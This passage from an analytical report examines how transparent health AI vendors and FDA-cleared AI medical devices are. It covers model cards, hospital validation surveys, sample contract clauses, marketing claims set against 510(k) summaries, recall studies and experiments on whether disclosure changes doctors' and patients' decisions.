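| CHAI registry | 36 backers | At least 2; no total given | None found |
| Transparent-AI | 8 vendors at launch, later at least 11 | At least 5 products added in 2024; no total given | None found |

An auditor could check the last two fairly easily by opening every entry and recording which fields the vendor left blank.

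### What hospitals check for themselves

A hospital that can't find a model card can test the software on its own patients' data. The best figures on such testing come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey. In 2023, about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in their record systems, and 61% of those had checked the models' accuracy on their own data, MedTech Dive reported.

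ASTP/ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* separates hospitals that checked any of their models from those that checked all or most of them. (ASTP/ONC is the newer name of the office behind the source attributes.)

| Check | Any models, 2023 | All or most, 2023 | Any models, 2024 | All or most, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
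| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after introduction | Not asked | Not asked | 79% | 58% |

The share of hospitals that did some checking barely changed, but those that checked became more thorough. In 2024, 15% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had evaluated accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether it had evaluated bias. Only about 3% reported no check for accuracy, and about 5% reported none for bias. The "don't know" answers are not reassuring, because the survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's IT.

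*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey and reported lower figures: 65.6% of hospitals had checked most or all of their models for accuracy and 52.9% for bias. One likely reason is that it included hospitals whose models were not part of the record system. In the same paper, 32.6% of hospitals did none of the three checks for most or all of their models. That group would include hospitals that tested only some of their models, so the share that checked nothing could be smaller.

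All these figures are self-reported, and only about half of the hospitals responded. "Evaluated" can also mean different things. In a separate survey of 25 health system executives, covered in Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, 92% of organisations evaluated outside AI tools before using them, but their methods ranged from formal test protocols to limited pilots.

ASTP/ONC reported that large hospitals and members of hospital systems were more likely to do local checks. Small independent hospitals therefore depend most on vendors' descriptions and probably have the least power to demand better ones.

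The surveys up to 2024 covered testing but not what vendors had disclosed. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) includes a question on the share of AI tools for which the hospital holds information such as training data, test results and intended use, and another on whether that information is available to the tools' users. The answers would come close to measuring what buyers obtain, and they were collected in a year when the source attributes were compulsory. Researchers have used the 2025 survey to study which hospitals use AI, but nobody appears to have published the answers to these two questions.

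### What vendors provide on request

Missing information slows purchases. When CHAI brought together 15 health systems to compare how they evaluate AI, the systems reported spending two weeks to two months on each product. Much of that time went to dealing with missing documents and making repeated requests to vendors. The systems wanted similar information, including the model's limitations and how the vendor had validated it and would monitor it.

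CHAI concludes that the information usually existed but was scattered across questionnaires, websites and emails. Nabla's head of information security similarly said that little of the content in the company's model card was new. CHAI has an interest in this explanation, because a registry can gather scattered information but can't supply results from tests that nobody ran. No one, including CHAI, seems to have counted how often vendors refuse to answer.

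Vendors sometimes refuse to share information, as the developer of the X-ray cancer tool did in the 2022 pilot. CHAI allows for this. In a January 2026 presentation, it asked vendors to share as much as they can without compromising their intellectual property, which leaves each vendor to decide where that limit lies.

European users ask for much the same information as American ones. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, an interview study from October 2026, found that they wanted to know what data a vendor had used, how the vendor had validated the tool and how people might misuse it. The study recommends that vendors give the size of the training dataset and the patients' sex and ethnicity, describe the final test data, and analyse possible bias.

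Buyers can also overlook documents they are entitled to. Makers of FDA-cleared imaging software must give customers instructions for use, which include information about the product's testing and performance. Wald writes that, in the ACR's experience, clinical users don't always know these instructions exist. A hospital should request them before buying, and Transparent-AI asks makers to post them online.

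Hospitals face growing outside pressure to ask such questions. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for responsible use of AI in June 2026, and transparency is part of one of its five areas (HIT Consultant, 2026). But the certification is voluntary and applies to the hospital rather than the vendor.

### Three contract terms

A contract can require a vendor to make disclosures that are otherwise voluntary. Hospitals rarely publish their contracts, so it is unclear how many already require this. The following examples are for a hospital buying software that checks chest X-rays for a disease. The numbers are illustrative, and a lawyer would need to adapt the wording.

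**Training data**

> Before signing, the vendor will state in writing how many patients and images it used to train the product, the countries and years they came from, the patients' age, sex and ethnicity, the scanner models, and who labelled the images. If the vendor does not know a fact, it will say so. If an answer is materially false, the hospital may end the contract and recover that year's fees.

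The second sentence is there because some developers don't know all these facts and might otherwise guess or leave the answer blank. If the vendor considers an answer a trade secret, the hospital can get it by agreeing to keep it confidential, but the public still won't see it.

**Local validation**

> Before clinical use, the vendor will let the hospital run the product for free on past X-rays the hospital selects, including at least 200 that show the disease. If the product detects the disease in fewer than 85% of the X-rays that show it, the hospital may cancel without charge. The hospital may publish the results.

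The clause sets a minimum number of X-rays that show the disease because sensitivity depends only on those. Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 X-rays, of which 50 show the disease, and the product detects 45. Its sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. If it detects 180 of 200 X-rays that show the disease, the interval narrows to about 85% to 93%.

If the vendor advertises 90% sensitivity and the contract sets the cut-off at 90%, a product that really achieves 90% would still fail almost half the time by chance. With a cut-off of 85%, that product would fail about 1% of the time, and one that achieves only 80% would pass about 4% of the time. A full contract would also limit false alarms, since a product could meet any sensitivity cut-off by flagging every X-ray.

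This kind of test also covers risks that no document would reveal. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Statement of Record for Senate HELP Committee Hearing on AI* notes that the "black box" nature of many systems makes their flaws harder for hospitals to find, and stresses ongoing testing.

**Notice of updates**

> The vendor will give 30 days' written notice before it changes the model, its alert threshold or its intended use. The notice will include a revised model card with the new version number and the results of both versions on the same test data. The vendor may install an urgent safety fix immediately if it notifies the hospital within two working days. The hospital may repeat its local test and suspend payment if the results are worse.

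This term matters because some makers can change a device without another FDA review. Asking for it is realistic, since Aidoc reports that it already updates its cards with every release. In its instructions for the card, CHAI recommends that developers issue a revised version, tied to the software's revision number, when the described uses change or a new risk appears. The term is broader than CHAI's recommendation because a model can become less accurate even though its uses and known risks stay the same.

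### Marketing claims compared with records

A buyer who has only a brochure can compare it with the public record. In *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence...*, Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023) compared the marketing of 119 devices with the devices' 510(k) summaries. They judged 96 consistent, 15 discrepant and 8 debatable, so about a fifth had at least a possible mismatch.

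A mismatch between a product's marketing and its 510(k) summary is a good reason to ask the maker whether the FDA reviewed the advertised function. It doesn't prove that the marketing was false, because an accurate brochure can easily go beyond a sparse summary. Even if the two match, that doesn't show that the product works.

Hospitals buying generative AI that summarises records often have only the vendor's figures, with no 510(k) summary to compare them with. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is a statement the AI has made up. At least four major Texas hospitals used its products. The Texas attorney general investigated and concluded that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled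 hospitals. The company denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without paying a fine.

To support the claim of a severe error rate below one in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a single severe error. This is because, when reviewers find no severe errors, the true rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about three divided by the number of summaries checked. A hospital could have asked how many summaries the company had checked, who checked them and what counted as "severe".

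The settlement binds Pieces for five years. When the company advertises a measure of accuracy, it must explain what the measure means and how it calculated the figure, or have an independent auditor substantiate it. It must also tell customers about its training data, the product's limitations and known harmful uses. Pieces is therefore legally required to disclose much of what CHAI's model card covers, but the settlement does not bind other vendors.

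### Whether patients are told

The pledge's promise to inform "users" about AI-generated content applies only to content that no person has reviewed or edited, and those users could be doctors as well as patients.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) measured how common the relevant uses were in 2025. The last column of the table shows how the pledge's wording applies to each use. The percentages are for US hospitals generally, most of which never signed the pledge.

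| Use of generative AI | Hospitals, 2025 | Would the pledge require notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Notes drafted from a recorded appointment | 73% | Not if the clinician checks the note |
| Messages to patients through the hospital's portal | 42% | Only if nobody reviews the message |
| Discharge summaries for patients | 34% | Only if nobody reviews the summary |
| Chatbots for patients | 32% | Yes, if the answers go out unreviewed |

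Chatbots are the clearest test because an auditor could open the one on each signatory's website and note whether it identifies itself as AI. Portal messages are harder to check because only patients and staff can see them. Of hospitals with a patient chatbot, 83% relied only on sources other than their record vendor, so a hospital's contract with its chatbot supplier should also cover the AI notice.

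State laws differ on whether providers must disclose AI-generated content that a professional has reviewed. Since January 2025, California has required hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to label clinical messages that generative AI produced for patients, and to explain how to reach a human. Like the pledge, the law exempts messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. A broader Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires providers that use AI in a patient's care to disclose it by the day treatment begins, except in an emergency.

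Members of the public seem to want more than the pledge offers. In *Building Trust* (2026), a Michigan study in which members of the public discussed what a health AI label should contain, participants strongly supported labels that inform patients. No published study appears to measure how often the pledge's signatories, or providers in California and Texas, notify patients. CHAI's template has a field for whether patient consent or disclosure is required or suggested, but a completed field shows only what the developer recommends, not whether any patient received notice.

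## What a low transparency score does and does not prove

A low transparency score shows that an auditor looked for certain facts in certain documents and did not find them. The score alone can't establish that the maker never tested the product, that customers know as little as the public, or that the product is unsafe, although readers often draw these conclusions and any of them may be true.

### Unpublished tests and missing tests

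A 510(k) summary might contain no clinical study because of a reporting gap or an evidence gap. In a reporting gap, the maker did a study, or may have done one, but did not publish it. In an evidence gap, nobody did one. A maker can close a reporting gap by publishing a few pages, but closing an evidence gap requires a new study.

Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter, researchers at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston who have helped to develop FDA-cleared devices, argue that critics often confuse the two. Their preprint, *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices*, separates the rigor of the tests behind an authorisation from outsiders' ability to see those tests. They developed the argument for radiology in a journal article of September 2025, which Carey, in *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards*, describes. It has four parts:

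- The FDA's framework is flexible by design, so the standards for each kind of device are partly unwritten. An outsider can't learn from the guidance alone what the agency demands.
- In the two researchers' experience, the agency expects test data from several clinical sites that played no part in training the model. It also expects the patients to resemble the intended population.
- The summary may leave such tests out. For software that takes measurements from scans, FDA guidance implies that synthetic "phantom" data can sometimes be enough. Diab and Lotter suspect that nearly all makers of such AI products used patients' data anyway, even where the summary doesn't mention it.
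- Summaries become less informative as a maker modifies its product and files further 510(k)s. An auditor who reads only the latest one may miss a test described in an earlier one.

They also object to treating all AI as one technology. Makers of software that assists radiologists mostly test it on existing scans, whereas prospective studies have become standard in other fields for devices that interpret images without a doctor. The lack of a prospective study is therefore normal for the assistive software but a serious omission for the autonomous devices.

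The argument is plausible, but its central claim is a suspicion based on experience with a limited number of devices. It has some independent support. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, found that public summaries average 11 pages, while full submissions often run to hundreds. Lin's team also found scientific papers for many devices whose summaries don't link to any papers. A statement that there was no clinical study can also mislead, because a maker that tested its software on stored scans might call that test nonclinical.

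However, the argument only makes it more likely that makers tested their software on real patients' data. It gives no reason to think that they ran many unpublished trials of how doctors perform with the software or whether patients benefit, so the gaps in that evidence are probably real. Diab and Lotter want stricter testing. They would end the option of testing AI devices only on phantoms and require prospective studies of software that interprets radiology images on its own. For AI that removes noise from images or reconstructs them, they would require studies in which radiologists read the resulting images, because technical measures don't fully capture whether a new image is good enough for diagnosis.

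The main reply is that clinicians and patients cannot use evidence they cannot see. The researchers who conducted the census of 1,357 devices told AuntMinnie, in *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, that missing public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep", but they called clinicians' lack of access to the agency's non-public information "a separate, real problem". This reply holds even if Diab and Lotter are right about the testing, because a hospital has to decide whether a device suits its own patients, who may differ from those in the tests. For example, about a third of the radiology trials in the census excluded pregnant patients. Diab and Lotter propose a mandatory reporting checklist for 510(k) summaries and an independent database of test results, both of which would help.

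The confusion between the two gaps often shows in the choice of verb. Sivakumar and colleagues wrote that 5% of radiology devices "underwent" prospective testing, although they had read only the public submission documents. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026), a review of the language people use about AI, makes the opposite mistake. It reports that 24% of 903 devices had no clinical study and that 44% had studies their makers did not publish. The figures appear to come from Windecker and colleagues, whose 44% combines the 24% that explicitly had no study with the 20% whose records don't mention one.

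A records request could help to settle the matter. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (2026) acknowledges that its researchers could not determine everything the FDA had considered without the full files. Anyone can request documents from a device's file under the US Freedom of Information Act, although the FDA removes trade secrets before releasing them. An auditor could randomly choose 30 devices whose summaries mention no clinical test, request the test reports, and score each device on both the summary and the fuller file. If all 30 files contained tests on patients' data, Diab and Lotter's suspicion would look well founded, although the true share of such devices without these tests could still be about 10%. The suspicion would look wrong if half the files contained no such tests. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

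### What customers know

A vendor that publishes little about its product may still inform its customers. Aidoc, for example, says it gives customers model cards, and makers of FDA-cleared imaging software must supply instructions for use. An auditor who has read only websites and public summaries therefore can't conclude that hospitals don't know how a product was tested.

To check whether customers are told more than the public, the auditor could request the product's instructions, model card and vendor correspondence from a hospital that already uses it, and score these on the same checklist. If the contract prevents the hospital from sharing the documents, its own staff could fill in the checklist and release only the scores. If a product scores 30% on public documents and 80% on customer documents, the main problem is public access. If it scores 30% on both, its customers are poorly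 informed too.

Customers often seem to lack information. The European interview study *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* describes a shortage of relevant information from manufacturers and notes that model cards are not yet widely used. It doesn't measure how many vendors provide too little information.

A buyer can start by asking the vendor three questions that Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, a co-author of the census, suggested to AuntMinnie: what the trial's registration number and main outcome are, whether the test patients resemble the buyer's own, and who was excluded. If the vendor answers with a full study report, the lack of public information was only a reporting gap. A refusal proves less, because the vendor may have no study or may not want to share it.

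### Disclosure without accuracy

Most audits record whether a maker has stated something, not whether the statement is true. Epic would have earned full marks for reporting its sepsis model's AUC, although researchers in Michigan later measured a much lower value. Pieces Technologies could have earned a mark for reporting its disputed error rate.

A maker can also raise its score by disclosing weak evidence. One that writes "we tested this product on 20 patients at one hospital" has answered two common audit questions. As Fehr and colleagues acknowledge, transparency alone does not guarantee that a product is safe or free of bias. It gives other people a chance to look for problems. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) offers the untested hypothesis that a summary can contain plenty of technical detail but little that helps a reader judge fairness.

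Official databases contain mistakes as well. Li's team used an AI model to classify 1,841 reports of incidents with AI devices as deaths, injuries or malfunctions, and the model disagreed with the vendor's label in 119 cases. Human reviewers then compared the two labels for a sample of these cases without knowing which was the model's. In cases where they had a preference, they chose the model's label 88% of the time. One vendor had reported an injury although the patient had died after an MRI examination. Other vendor labels overstated the harm, and the reviewers unanimously agreed that three reported "deaths" should have been labeled malfunctions.

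The best check on a performance claim is an independent test on other patients. An easier check is to compare the maker's documents with each other, as Clark and colleagues did with marketing and 510(k) summaries. Arithmetic can also expose errors. Suppose a maker reports that its software found 94.4% of the 50 cancers in a test set. Finding 47 would give 94% and finding 48 would give 96%, so 94.4% can't be a simple share of 50. There may be a good explanation, such as a statistical adjustment, but the auditor should ask for it.

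### Old products and new checklists

Some devices on the FDA's list date from the 1990s, decades before WHO or the three regulators published their recommendations. If an auditor applies a current checklist to such a device's original summary, the result cannot show whether the maker followed those recommendations, because they did not exist when the summary was written.

Suppose a checklist has 20 items, but only eight of them appeared in rules or guidance when the FDA cleared the product. The product's summary covers six of those eight and one of the other 12. It scores 35% on the whole list (7 of 20) but 75% on the items that applied at the time (6 of 8). The lower score is useful to a hospital that wants to know what the summary contains today, but it is an unfair measure of the maker's past conduct.

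An auditor can sort products by authorisation date and compare their scores to see whether age affects them. Lin and colleagues found results for subgroups in 8.7% of the summaries they read, but the share was several times higher for newer devices than for older ones. The average therefore understates how often buyers of recent products can expect to find these results. A maker that still sells an old product can't rewrite its 510(k) summary, but it can publish newer information elsewhere, such as on its website, so the product's age doesn't excuse a lack of current information. An auditor should therefore score the maker's current documents separately.

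### Limits that the audits share

The way the FDA compiles its list of AI-enabled devices may make US devices look more transparent than they are. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, the agency finds devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their summaries or classifications. A device whose summary never mentions AI may therefore be missing from the list and from every audit that relies on it.

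*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the list's 1,614 entries represent only about 1,195 distinct devices, because updated versions count separately. If later summaries contain less information, as Lotter says, scoring each one separately makes a frequently updated product look less transparent than its full public record shows it to be.

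Reading errors matter most for items that few summaries report. In Li's study, two regulatory experts agreed on about 86% of the answers about a device's testing and its differences from older devices. Suppose 5% of summaries report patients' race, and a reviewer finds all of them but also wrongly marks "yes" for 5% of the others. The published figure would be 9.75%, nearly double the true one. An auditor should have a second person check every "yes" on a rare item, which takes little time because there are so few.

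### Whether missing evidence predicts recalls

If makers that publish no tests also sell worse products, their devices should have more recalls. Two studies have examined this.

| | Lee and colleagues (2025) | Ren and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Group with missing evidence | No validation in the FDA summary | No information on a clinical study |
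| Result for that group | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) | Risk of recall 1.39 times as high (95% credible interval 0.84 to 3.52) |
| Adjusted for hardware | No | Yes |
| Adjusted for stock market listing | Yes | No |

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the FDA's list to its recall database in November 2024. The analysis adjusted for medical specialty and for whether the FDA cleared the device before or after the start of 2020. Of the 182 recall events, 109 involved errors in diagnosis or measurement, the kind of fault a good test might catch. The first year after clearance accounted for 43% of recalls, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

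Company type was the strongest predictor of recall in the study. Companies listed on the stock market made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and the odds of recall for their devices were 5.9 times as high. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push companies to launch products too early. Another possible explanation is that many large listed companies sell scanners, which can have mechanical as well as software faults. These companies may also have more staff to find and report problems, so their recalls may partly reflect closer monitoring.

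Hardware could explain much of the link between missing validation and recalls. In Lin's table of 40 recalled devices, 11 were recalled only for device failures such as short battery life, a faulty locking mechanism or grease that caused marks on images. A clinical test of the algorithm would not have prevented most of these. If makers of scanners also tend to leave clinical tests out of their summaries, missing validation will appear to predict recalls even if it has no effect on them.

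Ren and colleagues took hardware into account and found a much weaker link. For a typical radiology device with hardware, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% if the record includes a clinical study and 5.4% if it has no information on one. The ranges around these estimates, 1.2% to 12.7% and 1.6% to 19.2%, overlap heavily. The two studies are therefore compatible, but together they don't show that missing public evidence makes a recall more likely.

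Li's team looked at incident reports instead of recalls, in an analysis it describes as exploratory. Devices whose summaries reported clinical testing had a first incident report at 0.43 times the rate of other devices. The ratio was almost as low for hardware faults (0.48) as for software faults (0.39). Testing an algorithm on patients' data is unlikely to prevent hardware faults, so the devices with published tests probably differ from the rest in other ways too.

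The recall history of the older device that the maker used for comparison may be a more useful warning sign for buyers. New devices had their first incident report at about 6.5 times the rate if that older device had been recalled than if it had not. This doesn't prove that faults pass from one device to the next, because both may belong to a product family with a lot of hardware. But the summary nearly always names the older device, so a hospital can check it for recalls in minutes.

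Diab and Lotter's argument also complicates these studies, which all used public summaries to decide whether a maker had tested its device. If nearly all makers did run tests, the studies compared devices with published tests to devices with unpublished ones, and something other than a lack of testing must explain any link with recalls.

Later accounts of Lee's study have blurred this distinction. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* says regulators approved the affected devices "without clinical validation". The Radiology Business article *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data prior to FDA clearance* refers to validation "reported to the agency", although Lee's team had seen only what the agency published. The article also says that devices without validation were almost twice as likely to be recalled, but that figure seems to come from the average number of recalls per recalled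 device (3.4 without reported validation and 1.9 with a retrospective test), not the likelihood of a recall.

### Whether disclosure changes decisions

Publishing information can help patients only if somebody acts on it. Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* with 420 US family doctors and internists. The doctors read about MedAssist, an imaginary AI tool that advised on whether to prescribe an antidepressant or refer a patient for an ADHD assessment. Each doctor read either a five-sentence or a ten-sentence description, assigned at random. The longer version added where the developer had built and trained the tool, what data it had used, and the tool's AUC.

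The extra facts made no clear difference to the doctors' confidence, their view of the tool's effectiveness or their decisions. The largest effect on the main questions was that doctors' confidence in their own decision rose by 0.14 points on a five-point scale. This rise was no longer statistically significant after the team corrected for asking several questions.

This is evidence that a few extra lines of information do little for a busy doctor, but it doesn't show that disclosure is useless. The experiment varied how much information doctors received, not whether the information was good or bad. It therefore could not detect whether a model card does what a useful one should, which is to make doctors more confident in a suitable tool and less confident in an unsuitable one. The doctors also answered questions about an imaginary patient, and only about 4% of those invited took part.

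Patients responded more strongly in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026). In one of its two experiments, 340 US patients compared pairs of labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. The table shows how much each piece of information raised the chance that a patient would trust the app or agree to use it.

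| Change to the label | Trust (percentage points) | Use (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| States regulatory approval | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| Shows high instead of low accuracy | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| States that a health professional checks the results | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| States the benefit over usual care | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Patients opt in to data sharing instead of opting out | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| States that experts endorse the app | 7.3 | 9.0 |
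| Reports external instead of internal validation | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Describes proactive instead of reactive safety checks | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Labels can therefore change what patients say they would choose, but patients don't necessarily give the most weight to the most informative facts. Regulatory approval had the largest effect on trust, although clearance doesn't show that a device helps patients. External validation, which would have exposed the weakness of Epic's sepsis model, had very little effect. The two effects are not fully comparable, because some labels didn't mention approval but every label mentioned some kind of validation. Patients may also not have known why external validation matters. Information about accuracy affected trust twice as much among patients with high health literacy as among those with low health literacy.

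Experiments on AI explanations address a different question, since an explanation covers why the software reached a particular result, while a model card describes the whole product. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review of such research, found that explanations often, but not always, helped doctors trust accurate systems and doubt unreliable ones. It also found that doctors often couldn't tell the software's correct recommendations from its incorrect ones, which is a reason to catch unsuitable products before doctors start using them.

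Hospital staff who choose the software are best placed to act on a model card, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether model cards change what they buy. Researchers could give purchasing teams the same product file with or without a card listing a serious limitation, such as a lack of test patients over 75. They could then count how many teams notice the limitation, ask the vendor about it or reject the product.
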